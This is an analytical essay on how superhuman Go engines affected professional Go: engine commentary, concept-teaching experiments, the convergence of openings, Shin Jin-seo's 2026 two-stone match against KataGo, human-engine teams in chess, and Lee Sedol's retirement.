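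People therefore supply the reasons behind the engine's evaluations. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026), a study of about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube, describes the commentators as interpreters of the engine's output. The screen shows the engine's evaluation, and the professional explains what it might mean. A good explanation helps viewers follow the game, but it is still one professional's theory about the move.

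Such a theory can still lead to real understanding. Li Zhe's theory about the 3-3 invasion, for example, led him to try the invasion much earlier in the game than Master had, when he had no engine move to copy. Although one example does not refute Nam, who was speaking of general principles, it shows that professionals were doing more than repeating game records.

*AI Finds A Way* notes that models can now justify their actions in English, which could help people learn from them. How much such an explanation helps a Go player depends on whether it gives the actual reason the search favoured the move. A fluent program could justify a bad move just as convincingly.

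Researchers have also looked for familiar Go ideas inside the engines. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used about 10,000 games with written comments by human players. It tested whether a network's internal activity in a given position could predict that the commentator had used a term such as *atari*, which means that a stone is one move from capture. The activity could predict these terms both in a network trained on human games and in one trained on self-play, and the predictions worked best in the later layers.

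An engine can therefore develop something like a human concept without human teaching, which gives professionals some common ground with it. But the method finds only concepts that people have already named, and the ones professionals most need to learn may not have names.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find those missing concepts and teach them to people, using chess instead of Go. They worked with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play.

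A concept in this experiment is a pattern in the network's internal activity. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. For each pattern, they trained another AI program on chess positions that showed it clearly, and they kept the pattern only if that program could apply what it learned to new positions. They also removed patterns that were already common in human games.

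Four grandmasters took part. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
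| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players did better on the final puzzles. Those positions were new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering the earlier answers. This is better evidence of understanding than any of the five tests on Go games, in which the researchers could not tell what a player had already studied.

The percentages come from small samples, though, with 12 puzzles in each phase for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. If both sets were equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in forty. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions, and the fourth improved by one puzzle.

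The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and quality, so the two sets may not have been equally hard. No comparison group of grandmasters solved both sets without the teaching in between, so some of the improvement could come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers also caution that a concept one program can teach another may not suit people, and they suspect that players sometimes fell back on familiar strategies even after learning a new one. The puzzles do not show whether any of the grandmasters later used the concepts in their own games.

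Go professionals who train with KataGo have a harder task than these grandmasters did. Schut and colleagues had already isolated each concept and collected several positions that illustrated it. A professional reviewing a game sees only the positions that arose in it, and nothing shows which of them depend on the same idea.

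## Did play become more inventive or more uniform?

Since superhuman engines arrived, professional games have departed from the historical record at an earlier move, according to the Novelty Index in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. Over the same years, players and fans have complained that every game opens alike. These can both be true, because the index compares a game with past games, while players and fans are comparing it with other games from the same year.

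### The complaint

Michelle Kim reports that in 2021, four years after losing to AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie told a Chinese news outlet that he felt as fans did about seeing the same openings over and over, and that it was "very tiring and painful to watch". He had helped start the trend with his 3-3 invasions in the spring of 2017.

The former world champion Chang Hao made a similar point in an August interview with the Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026). He thinks people knew only a small part of Go before engines, and he advises players to treat the engine as a friend and learn from it. But he also thinks top players' openings and styles have become standardised. Highly individual styles seem to him to be disappearing, such as the "cosmic" style of the Japanese player Takemiya Masaki, who built huge frameworks towards the centre.

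Nie Weiping, China's most famous player of the 1980s, installed an engine-based training system at his Go school. According to a February 2026 article in Xinmin Weekly, he encouraged pupils to use it to break out of fixed ways of thinking, but warned them that relying on it too much would make their openings more alike.

In the Korean league's study, the average player matched the engine's first choice on only about 31 of 108 moves. Many players told Michelle Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what an engine suggests, but this can't be literally true of the average professional, at least if it means the engine's first choice. Each player makes 25 of those 50 moves. If all 25 matched, only six of the player's other 83 moves would match, which is far too few because many later moves are forced and any professional would find them.

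The players' claim is easier to believe if they meant any of the moves an engine rates highly, because early in the game there are often several. There is also good evidence for a milder version of the claim. Gao found that match rates rose, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) replayed 300 years of human games with an engine like AlphaGo Zero and found that players' moves matched the engine's choices more and more often over the centuries, with a steep rise from 2017.

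Even so, players who agree with an engine do not necessarily agree with one another, because two players who both follow KataGo will play different moves from different positions. Researchers have to compare players' games directly to test Ke Jie's complaint.

### Fewer corner patterns

Choi and colleagues made such a comparison in *The dual edges of AI*. They started with 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, which contain about 15 million moves by 1,714 players.

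They took each game's pattern of eight alternating moves only from the quarter of the board where the first fight took place, because the stones there affect later fights elsewhere. They discarded cases in which the players did not alternate, for instance because one played elsewhere on the board. This left 52,507 games by 1,454 players.

The researchers tracked old knowledge by tracing the use of the five most popular patterns from before February 2017 through all 19 years. All five quickly fell out of favour. They looked for new knowledge by doing the same with the five most popular patterns from after that date. Professionals had rarely played four of these before then.

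Choi and colleagues also used an engine's win rates to compare how evenly the old and new patterns leave the two players, and found the new ones much better balanced. That is some evidence that the new patterns are better joseki and not just newer ones, although players had learned them from the same kind of engine used to evaluate them.

The researchers call this the creation of new knowledge. Their counts show which patterns professionals used, but not who thought of them. A pattern a player copied from Leela Zero counts the same as one a player worked out alone.

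The new patterns also took up a much larger share of play than the old favourites had. Choi and colleagues measured this in two ways. One is the combined share of the year's four most popular patterns. The other is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

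If *n* patterns are equally popular, the index is 1/*n*. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration.

| | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most popular patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| HHI | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |
| Equivalent number of equally popular patterns | About 200 | About 20 |

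By this measure, professionals went from playing the equivalent of 200 corner patterns to 20 within a few years. This supports Ke Jie's impression that he was watching the same openings.

The study compares the years before and after February 2017 but has no comparison group of professionals who went without engines. It also leaves out corners where a player broke off before the eighth move. If professionals now leave corners unfinished more often and in more varied ways, the results would not reflect that variety.

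#### The strongest players converged most

Choi and colleagues ranked players each year and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. Before 2017, the two groups' patterns were about equally concentrated. Afterwards both became much more concentrated, especially the top tenth's. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those the top tenth used and 52.6 per cent of those the bottom tenth used.

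The same ten patterns had made up only 4.02 and 2.48 per cent in 2003. Players in 2003 had other favourites, so the increase does not mean that play became sixteen or twenty times more uniform. In every year before engines, the top four patterns alone made up at least 8 per cent.

The researchers think the best players adopted the new patterns more because they were better at working out what a pattern achieves and how to continue from it. Top players also had the most to gain from a stronger teacher, since no human could teach them much.

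That explanation is plausible, but the data would look the same if top players studied for longer, or if their opponents were better at punishing an inferior joseki. It is also hard to reconcile with the same researchers' work on opening mistakes, in which the weakest professionals reduced their errors slightly more than the strongest, even though the strongest used more engine-recommended patterns.

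### New games from fewer joseki

Games can become both more novel and more alike. Suppose professionals have been using ten joseki, any of which can appear in any of the four corners. That allows 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. Then, after studying with engines, they all replace those ten with the same three new ones. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations are now possible, all of them new.

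The players' repertoire has shrunk from ten joseki to three, which eliminates over 99 per cent of the possible boards. Yet none of the remaining 81 boards appears in the record, because nobody played these three joseki before. Each early game stops matching any recorded game as soon as one of the new joseki departs from the old ones, so the Novelty Index rises sharply.

New sequences can keep appearing for some time after that. If the players finish one corner before starting the next, they can take the four corners in 24 different orders, which makes 81 × 24 = 1,944 sequences of moves. Players usually switch between corners, which allows far more. Thousands of games could therefore be new as whole-board sequences even though every corner followed one of the same three joseki.

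In both the example and the real data, a smaller number of new patterns suddenly replaced the old ones, though real professionals still play more than three joseki.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* distinguishes novelty, which is how far a single work departs from what came before, from diversity, which is how much contemporary works differ from one another. The paper describes a brainstorming experiment in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. All the ideas that people produced without help were unique, but 94 per cent of those produced with ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently gave their toy the same name. In a related experiment, each person's own ideas were about as varied with the program as without it, but the group's ideas were less varied because everyone was drawing on the same source.

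Almost all professional Go players prepare their openings with an engine before a game, the leading amateur Hu Yuqing told Xinmin Weekly, and most rely on the same few programs. Players can still choose different moves, but they may prefer a line they have studied in depth, especially against an opponent who has studied it too.

### Was play already becoming uniform?

Choi and colleagues' data begin in 2003, but fashions in Go openings had changed many times before then. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) tracks these changes through 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024.

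He classified each game by its first two moves, Black's and White's, treating rotated and mirrored boards as the same. Players have used 256 such openings, but just eight of them account for 90 per cent of games. To measure variety, Beheim calculated the effective number of openings in each period:

effective number = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

*pᵢ* is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. Two openings with half the games each give an effective number of 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10, the number is about 1.4, since most games open the same way. The effective number for the whole database is 11.1.

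After the Second World War, variety was greatest in the early 1980s. It then fell, reaching a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived.

This complicates Chang Hao's account. Takemiya developed his cosmic style during the period of varied play that ended in the 1980s. Much of the variety in first moves had disappeared before professionals had engines to copy. He was also an early champion of opening on the star point, which was then an experiment. Around 1985, games in which both players began on star points in neighbouring corners became hugely popular and displaced many rarer openings.

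Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next. This yearly change peaked in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. Players seem to have revised their openings quickly and then slowed down.

The measures differ in what they compare and how much of the game they cover, which explains why they seem to conflict.

| Measure | What it compares | Moves covered | After engines arrived |
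|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty Index | A game with all earlier games | First 60, whole board | Rose sharply |
| Beheim's year-to-year change | A year's openings with the previous year's | First two | Peaked in 2018, then fell back |
| Beheim's effective number | Games of the same year with one another | First two | Rose moderately |
| Choi and colleagues' HHI | Games of the same year with one another | First eight in a corner | Rose tenfold, so variety fell |

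The last two rows are compatible because the first two moves usually just claim a corner each, so players can vary where they put those stones and still follow the same few patterns once a fight begins. Beheim's own analysis of longer openings is consistent with this. When he followed games to the seventh move, openings with star points in neighbouring corners had fewer common continuations in the engine era than in the years before.

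He also measured the distance between games by counting how many of the first 50 moves one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one game into another. On a map of these distances, games form clusters that depend mainly on the first three moves. The engine era added no new clusters. Nothing since AlphaGo compares with the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned centuries-old openings and tried many alternatives. Even engines that learned without human games settled on the main families of openings that people had already found.

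#### Engines or a more connected profession?

Beheim links the long decline in variety to how players are connected. In a connected profession, a good idea spreads quickly and replaces the alternatives. Beheim used records of who played whom to identify communities of players, and found that variety fell over the decades as many small communities gave way to a few large ones.

An authority's opinion can also make a move disappear. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a particular eighth move in one opening was gaining popularity and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised it, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

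*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* therefore warns against blaming AI for convergence without separating the effect of the engines from that of the networks that spread their moves. In Choi and colleagues' figures, the share of the four most popular corner patterns stayed between 8 and 13 per cent for about 15 years, while the internet was already connecting players around the world. It then tripled within a few years of the engines' release. Better connections probably helped the new patterns to spread, but they can't easily explain why the change was so sudden.

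Engines also have a wider reach than any human authority. Go Seigen passed judgement on one move in one opening, but every professional can use KataGo to evaluate any move in any opening.

### Has the contest moved to the middle game?

If both players know the opening, they have to win later in the game. Michelle Kim writes that the most important part of the game is now the middle, where she thinks raw calculation matters more than creativity.

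Cerioli and colleagues provide some support for the first part of this. The strategic tension they measure peaks in the middle game, and it has been consistently higher since 2016 than from 2000 to 2015. Professionals therefore reach the middle game with more left to fight over. They also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones. But the rise in tension began before AlphaGo, so engines can't fully explain it.

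Those changes are also hard to explain as copying. In tournaments between engines of mixed strength, the programs play farther from the previous move than people do and make contact less often. Modern professionals have moved in the opposite direction, playing closer to the previous move and making contact more often.

No one has measured whether middle games have become more or less alike. The Novelty Index can't measure this, because nearly every game's exact sequence of moves is already new by that stage. A researcher would need to compare other features of play, such as how often players sacrifice groups or invade frameworks, and see how much individual players differ.

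Michelle Kim's examples suggest that individual styles survive in the middle game. She describes Shin Jin-seo as combative, with machine-like poise, and Kim Chae-young as skilled at navigating chaotic positions. If fans can still tell the players apart by such qualities, the middle game involves more than raw calculation.

### What the knowledge claim needs

The knowledge claim covers both what humans know and what they invent. The part about what they know requires them to learn something new, but it can hold even if play becomes less varied. If engines reveal that a familiar joseki loses two points for one side, professionals will stop playing it, and their games will look more alike because they know more. Chang Hao evidently finds the two compatible, since he believes both that engines revealed the part of Go humans hadn't seen and that styles are converging.

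Game records also show only what professionals choose to play. A player may understand fifty joseki but use only four in tournaments because the others are slightly worse.

Choi and colleagues' corner patterns are better evidence for the claim than the Novelty Index. Professionals now use sequences they had hardly played before, and an engine rates them as fairer to both sides. Players have certainly learned which sequences work, but it is less clear how well they understand them.

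There is less evidence that people are inventing more. Li Zhe's early 3-3 invasion is one example, but nobody has counted how many popular new patterns began with a person. Counting them would require finding patterns that professionals played before any engine recommended them.

Invention may also depend on variety in the long run. When everyone plays the same few patterns, professionals learn a lot about the positions that follow and little about any others. Most of the experimental openings of the 1930s disappeared, but a handful became a lasting part of the game, and no one could have known at the start which ones would last. Engines may make the loss of such experiments matter less, since a player can now test an odd opening at home in minutes, though the player still has to be curious enough to try it.

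## Can the best humans still compete with a Go engine, or add to one?

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, does not think he can beat a Go engine on even terms. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favor, losing the first and winning the other two. The match gives a rough measure of how far the best human trails the engine. Most of the evidence on whether a human can still make an engine stronger comes from chess.

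### Two stones against KataGo

The Hankyung media group organised the match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. The first idea, when Demis Hassabis visited South Korea in April, was a game between Shin and AlphaGo, but Google opposed it, according to 이 (2026) in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. KataGo was the obvious substitute because more Korean professionals train with it than with any other engine.

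Shin picked the handicap. He said that he couldn't win an even game, that he would probably be the favourite with three stones, and that two were worth a try.

The two stones gave Shin an extra move, and since White received only half a point of komi, he also kept the usual advantage of going first. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that together these are worth about 18 points. IT之家 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) that the engine estimate at the start of the second game was an 18.5-point lead and a 99 per cent win rate for Shin. Between equal players, a lead of that size would normally decide the game.

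Shin had five hours per game and then a single 30-second countdown. KataGo had no main time and had to play every move within 20 seconds. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. These are gaming cards from 2020, so a keen amateur could build a similar machine. The organisers also stopped KataGo from searching while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

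| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo opened the first game by approaching a corner stone from unusually far away. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, and became too cautious. He then tried to compensate by starting a fight in the centre. His win rate began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

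For the second game, Shin planned to leave KataGo less room. He steered play in the lower right corner into the flying knife, a very long joseki whose Chinese name comes from the professional Mi Yuting. The sequence lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board. Shin's win rate was still 99 per cent when it ended.

The plan worked for two reasons. First, an engine usually catches up with a human by gaining a fraction of a point at a time, and a settled corner offers no more chances to do that. Second, Shin had memorised the sequence from KataGo's analysis. Morse points out that KataGo has no information about what its opponent has studied. It therefore had no basis for avoiding a complicated corner in which Shin could match it move for move.

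By move 160 Shin's lead was down to 6 points. He cut through a white group in the centre, which raised the lead to 8. But the position had become harder to control, so his win rate dipped below 99 per cent for the first time, and it later fell as low as 89 per cent. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He found the right sequence and won after about four hours and 50 minutes.

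The third game had no comparable fight. Shin took secure territory, attacked at move 80 and built a large framework from the top of the board into the centre. Most of that framework became points. The headline of 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying that he played his own Go instead of imitating AI. He also wanted a less favourable handicap next time.

The second game almost certainly lasted 290 moves. Two Korean news agencies reported that number, in 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and 하 (2026), *바둑 세계 1위 신진서, AI 카타고와 2국 승리…1승1패 균형*, while 羊城晚报 reported 299.

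They also give two figures for the prize, 300 million won and 250 million won. Shin could have earned at most 300 million. He earned 250 million, made up of 50 million for each of the three games he played and another 50 million for each of his two wins. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) confirms that total. He also received a Genesis G90 car, worth about 100 million won, for winning at least two games.

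### How far behind is the best human?

Shin became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and he did it with a two-stone handicap (천). The headlines of PC Gamer (*Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*) and 서울신문 (*신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, 2026) omit the handicap. The 서울신문 headline calls Shin the first human to break through KataGo's wall, although the article's summary mentions the handicap.

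The result was still a surprise. Most people in Korean Go had thought a single win would be a success for Shin, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, Guancha also reports that KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals in two-stone handicap games.

Similar games take place regularly online. FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox server. Morse estimates that it wins about 90 per cent of these games, slightly fewer against the best players and more against the average professional. When a human wins, the margin is usually 0.5 or 1.5 points, so he considers Shin's 11.5-point margin absurd.

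Other well-known players have struggled against engines despite a two-stone head start. Ke Jie received two stones from FineArt in January 2018 and resigned after 77 moves. Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with a match against the Korean engine HanDol. He won the first two-stone game only after HanDol overlooked a simple capture, and he lost the other.

Three games are a small sample, but Shin's chance of winning each one was probably better than the roughly 10 per cent that professionals have against FineArt. With a 10 per cent chance in each game, he would have won at least two of the three only about 3 times in 100. His chance may still have been below 50 per cent, because a player with a 30 per cent chance in each game would win such a match about 22 times in 100.

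Shin's strength explains part of the difference. Morse thinks Shin dominates Go more than Magnus Carlsen dominates chess. The conditions in Seoul were also easier than those on Fox, where players have one minute per move. In the second game, KataGo could have used at most about 48 minutes for its 145 moves, which leaves around four hours for Shin. That averages only about 100 seconds a move, but he could play the memorised joseki quickly and save his time for the fight in the centre.

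KataGo was probably not playing at its most dangerous either. It normally searches as if its opponent were as strong as itself, but its developer, David Wu, and his collaborators also trained it on games in which one side could search many more positions than the other. In this handicap mode, KataGo tends to play aggressive moves that a weaker player is likely to answer badly. Morse believes that the organisers had turned the mode down or off, but his evidence is mixed. The strange approach move in the first game looked to him like a product of handicap mode, and he cannot explain why KataGo would have played it without that setting.

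Under the conditions of the match, the gap between the best human and KataGo is around two stones, or 18 points. This agrees with Shin's view that he would have been the favourite with a three-stone handicap. The gap might have been larger if KataGo had used its handicap mode and searched during Shin's turns.

The third game probably understates the gap between Shin and KataGo. Shin started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only 7 points, about the value of moving first. Morse notes that this implies Shin could have held his own as Black in an even game without komi, but does not believe it. Shin gave up some of those points on purpose to simplify the position, which was safe because he had a big lead. In an even game, every such concession would have put him behind.

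KataGo probably has little room left to improve. Morse is confident that it is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, and suspects that the gap is no more than the 7 or 8 points of komi. If he is right, a perfect player would be roughly 26 to 33 points better than Shin. Nobody has a perfect player to compare with, so Morse estimates the gap indirectly, from how narrowly top engines beat one another.

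### Did training with engines make the difference?

According to Guancha, the Korean news agency Yonhap took the result as proof that human players can still compete with top engines and keep improving. The score is weak evidence of improvement, because Shin and the organisers chose a handicap that would make the games competitive. A close match was likely whether or not humans had become stronger over the previous decade.

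No player could have taken the same test before 2016, because the best engines of that time were still receiving handicap stones from professionals. Lee Sedol at his peak might have needed two stones against KataGo, or four. We can't tell which from his games against AlphaGo, because he played them without a handicap against a program much weaker than KataGo.

Comparing Shin with other current professionals does not isolate the effect of training with engines either, because they have trained with engines too. They still lose about nine in ten of their two-stone games against FineArt, so this training alone is not enough to compete with an engine at a two-stone handicap.

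In January 2019, Shin, then 18, lost to HanDol and said it would be "a little difficult" for his generation to win even if they worked hard, Aju News reported. After seven years of training with engines, he still holds that view about games without a handicap.

Morse calls Shin the strongest player in history by a clear margin. But he also thinks great players of the past, such as Go Seigen, could nearly match today's top 50 professionals without having seen an engine. If so, Shin's talent explains more of his result than the training all his rivals share. This is one teacher's judgement, and measurements of opening moves suggest that those older players would play at least that part of the game worse.

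The second game shows the clearest benefit from an engine. According to Morse, professionals still make mistakes in the flying knife against one another, and Shin played it almost perfectly against KataGo because he had learned the answers from KataGo. This supports the claim that engines have made players more skilled, but only in the narrow form that the memorisation hypothesis allows. The remaining 237 moves were split between Shin and KataGo, and he had to find most of his without a prepared answer. The first game shows the limits of memorisation, since one unfamiliar move in the opening upset his plans.

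Holding a lead against an engine is also a different skill from beating a person. 羊城晚报 notes that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent assumes the engine has already worked out the continuation. The human therefore avoids fights and tries to finish with some of the handicap left. The same caution would often lose an even game against another professional, who makes mistakes too. Morse says that top players no longer apply most of what they learn from playing engines to their games against people.

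The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year with the world's best player at the time. That could become a good measure of whether human players are getting stronger, but only if the engine stays the same. Morse has heard that next year they may switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo search during its opponent's time. A loss under those settings would not mean Shin had become weaker. Including one game each year against the 2026 version, on the same hardware, would make the results comparable.

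### Five professionals and two pairs

DeepMind tried other ways of matching humans with AlphaGo at the Wuzhen summit in May 2017. In one game, five Chinese world champions (Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang) played AlphaGo as a team, discussing their moves, and resigned.

A team can catch a blunder that one tired player would miss, but it is much less likely to catch an error that all its members share. These five had learned the same joseki and the same principles, including some that professionals were about to abandon because of AlphaGo, so their agreement didn't guarantee that a move was good.

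The other experiment was the Pair Go game, in which Lian Xiao and AlphaGo beat Gu Li and AlphaGo. Either pair would almost certainly have been the underdog against AlphaGo alone. Partners in Pair Go may not discuss their moves, so the human plays half the pair's moves unaided. If the gap between a top professional and an engine is about 18 points when the human plays every move, it should be around 9 when the human plays every other move.

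For a human to add strength, the team must divide the work better. The engine should propose moves, and the human should overrule it only for a good reason. Chess players have been trying this since the 1990s.

### Human-engine teams in chess

Garry Kasparov organised the first major experiment in computer-assisted chess in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a chess program on a computer beside the board. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers. In a 2010 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, he explained that the program had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

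The match therefore showed that an engine can narrow the gap between two people. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either man was stronger than the engine he used.

Freestyle chess tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and computers, came closer to testing that. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win one on the Playchess server, beating teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, a chess supercomputer that had crushed the English grandmaster Michael Adams the same year, also entered and did badly. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good way of working with their computers could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

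This became the standard example of human-machine partnership, and it is a reasonable one for 2005. Engines still misjudged some long-term plans and blocked positions, and their evaluations often conflicted. A person who noticed a conflict could have the programs search that position more deeply, even without knowing the right move. But the event was not a controlled test, because competitors used different hardware and programs, and chance has a large effect on a knockout stage of a few games.

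The advantage did not last. In 2017 an engine entry called Zor won a large freestyle tournament, ahead of every team in which humans helped choose the moves. Correspondence chess also suggests that humans now add little to engines. Its players have days for each move and may use any engine, yet they have drawn nearly every game in recent world championship finals. If some of them could regularly improve on their engines' choices, they should win more often.

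Humans probably stopped adding strength to chess engines sometime between the mid-2000s and the late 2010s. The exact date is unknown because no one played long matches year after year between a human-engine team and the same engine alone on equal hardware. Even now, humans may add a little strength in correspondence chess. Small inaccuracies often don't lose a chess game, so a team could play slightly better than its opponent's engine and still only draw.

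### What could a professional add to KataGo?

A human partner would have to be very selective about overruling KataGo. Morse describes typical slips of about a tenth of a point in KataGo's games against itself. If overruling KataGo correctly gains 0.1 points and overruling it wrongly loses 0.5, the human has to be right five times in six to break even. Shin sometimes disagrees with KataGo's recommendations when he comments on his games, but nobody has published a count of how often he is right.

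Humans would have the best chance in positions where the engine's error is large. Morse thinks that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of the resulting positions was best. Morse's view is hard to reconcile with the first game, which Shin lost after starting a fight, although Shin may have read the moves correctly and misjudged the resulting position. That view does fit the mistakes that KataGo's developers ask people to report, which mostly involve very complicated questions of whether a group of stones will live or die.

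Researchers have also found positions that strong Go engines badly misjudge. KataGo's developers have since trained it on the known cases, and as of August 2026 Morse says the best-known exploit no longer works, though he expects others exist. Shin did not use any of these weaknesses to win.

Repairs like these reduce what a human partner can offer, because each error someone identifies becomes training material for the next version. More computing time can also replace some of the partner's help. During the fight in the second game, people who ran KataGo at home for longer than 20 seconds a move found alternatives that might have made Shin's task harder. A fair test would therefore have to give the engine playing alone as much thinking time as the team.

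A human might be more useful in choosing what to play against a particular person. Someone who knew that Shin had memorised the flying knife could have told KataGo to avoid it, which would have left more of the board open. But this would only help against humans, whom KataGo already beats easily on even terms. A human working with KataGo would have to beat KataGo alone to support the claim that the partnership is stronger.

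Go would be a better game than chess for testing whether a human can add to an engine, because a komi with a half point rules out draws and even a small advantage should show up as extra wins. Shin could use KataGo's analysis in a long series against the same version of KataGo on the same hardware, taking each colour half the time, but nobody appears to have organised such a series.

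## What happened to Go as a profession and a spectacle?

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). His retirement is the best-known evidence against the livelihood claim (that human Go can thrive even though engines are stronger). Lee had several reasons to stop, however, which weakens this evidence.

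### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired partly because of a dispute over money. He was suing the Korea Baduk Association for the return of his membership fees, and he did not deny that the conflict had influenced his decision, according to TNW's *World champion Go player retires* (2019). TNW writes that he quit the association in May 2016, two months after the AlphaGo match. But he resigned from the same association in 2019, so in 2016 he had probably left a separate body that represents the players.

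Lee had been arguing about money since long before AlphaGo. Go associations take a share of their professionals' prize money, and in 2009 he was fighting the Korean association over its share of international winnings and refused to play in the Korean League. When other professionals came under pressure to punish him, he announced his retirement, according to *History of Topics 2009* (2009) by Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association. He later came back.

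Lee was also past his best when he retired. Power (2019), in *The Power Report*, did not find the retirement surprising and put the peak of Lee's career in 2014, when he beat Gu Li 6–2 in a long match. Lee had hinted at retiring in March 2019 after losing a special match to Ke Jie, according to Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*. Futurism adds that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues. The claim about China is hard to believe, since other South Koreans were playing in its league at the time.

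Engines probably still mattered a great deal, because Lee has given the same explanation for years and it fits the kind of player he was. In August 2026 he told 연 that he had wanted to advance Go technique and inspire people by showing them a way forward. He could no longer do that once everyone had to understand and follow the engines, which was a greater loss for him than it would have been for a player who cares mainly about winning.

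### What Lee has said and done since

Lee's later statements are more mixed than the famous quotation. In March 2024, he wrote on Google's blog that Go had become even more popular in Korea after the match and that students could learn far more by studying engines' games. He was helping Google celebrate 20 years in Korea, so he was unlikely to complain there. Four months later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he told the New York Times that people used to be in awe of originality and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared.

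By 2026 he was more hopeful about Go itself. He told Michelle Kim that every player dreams of a masterpiece, meaning a flawless game between equals that stays close to the end. "Maybe AI can help us play a masterpiece," he said. That September, according to 장, he said that after years of studying engines, players understood them well enough to have started playing a human kind of Go again. He thinks understanding three out of ten engine moves is enough to make someone a top-ranked player.

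If Lee is right, that also supports the knowledge claim. But this is his impression, and he gave no examples of the new human style. He told reporters in 2019 that he no longer followed Go news.

Lee Se-dol teaches at a university, designs board games, writes, gives talks and appears on television. The Korean news site Wikitree (2026) reported that in March 2026 he appeared on stage with the head of Enhans, a company that makes AI agents, and described what he would want from a Go program. In October the broadcaster KBS began a five-part series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he washes skyscraper windows and delivers yogurt drinks. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes these as jobs that machines cannot do for now.

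The title is a joke, but Lee was serious when he said at the launch that he was still "looking for something to replace Go", according to The Korea Daily's *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards* (2026). In seven years he has found plenty of ways to earn a living, but nothing that means as much to him as Go. He told 연 that if he could go back to 2016, he would still play AlphaGo, but would prepare better.

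### Why others carry on

Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, holds the position that Lee said was not worth reaching. He told Michelle Kim that his Go can still tell "a story that only a human can". He also said that AI keeps him from being arrogant.

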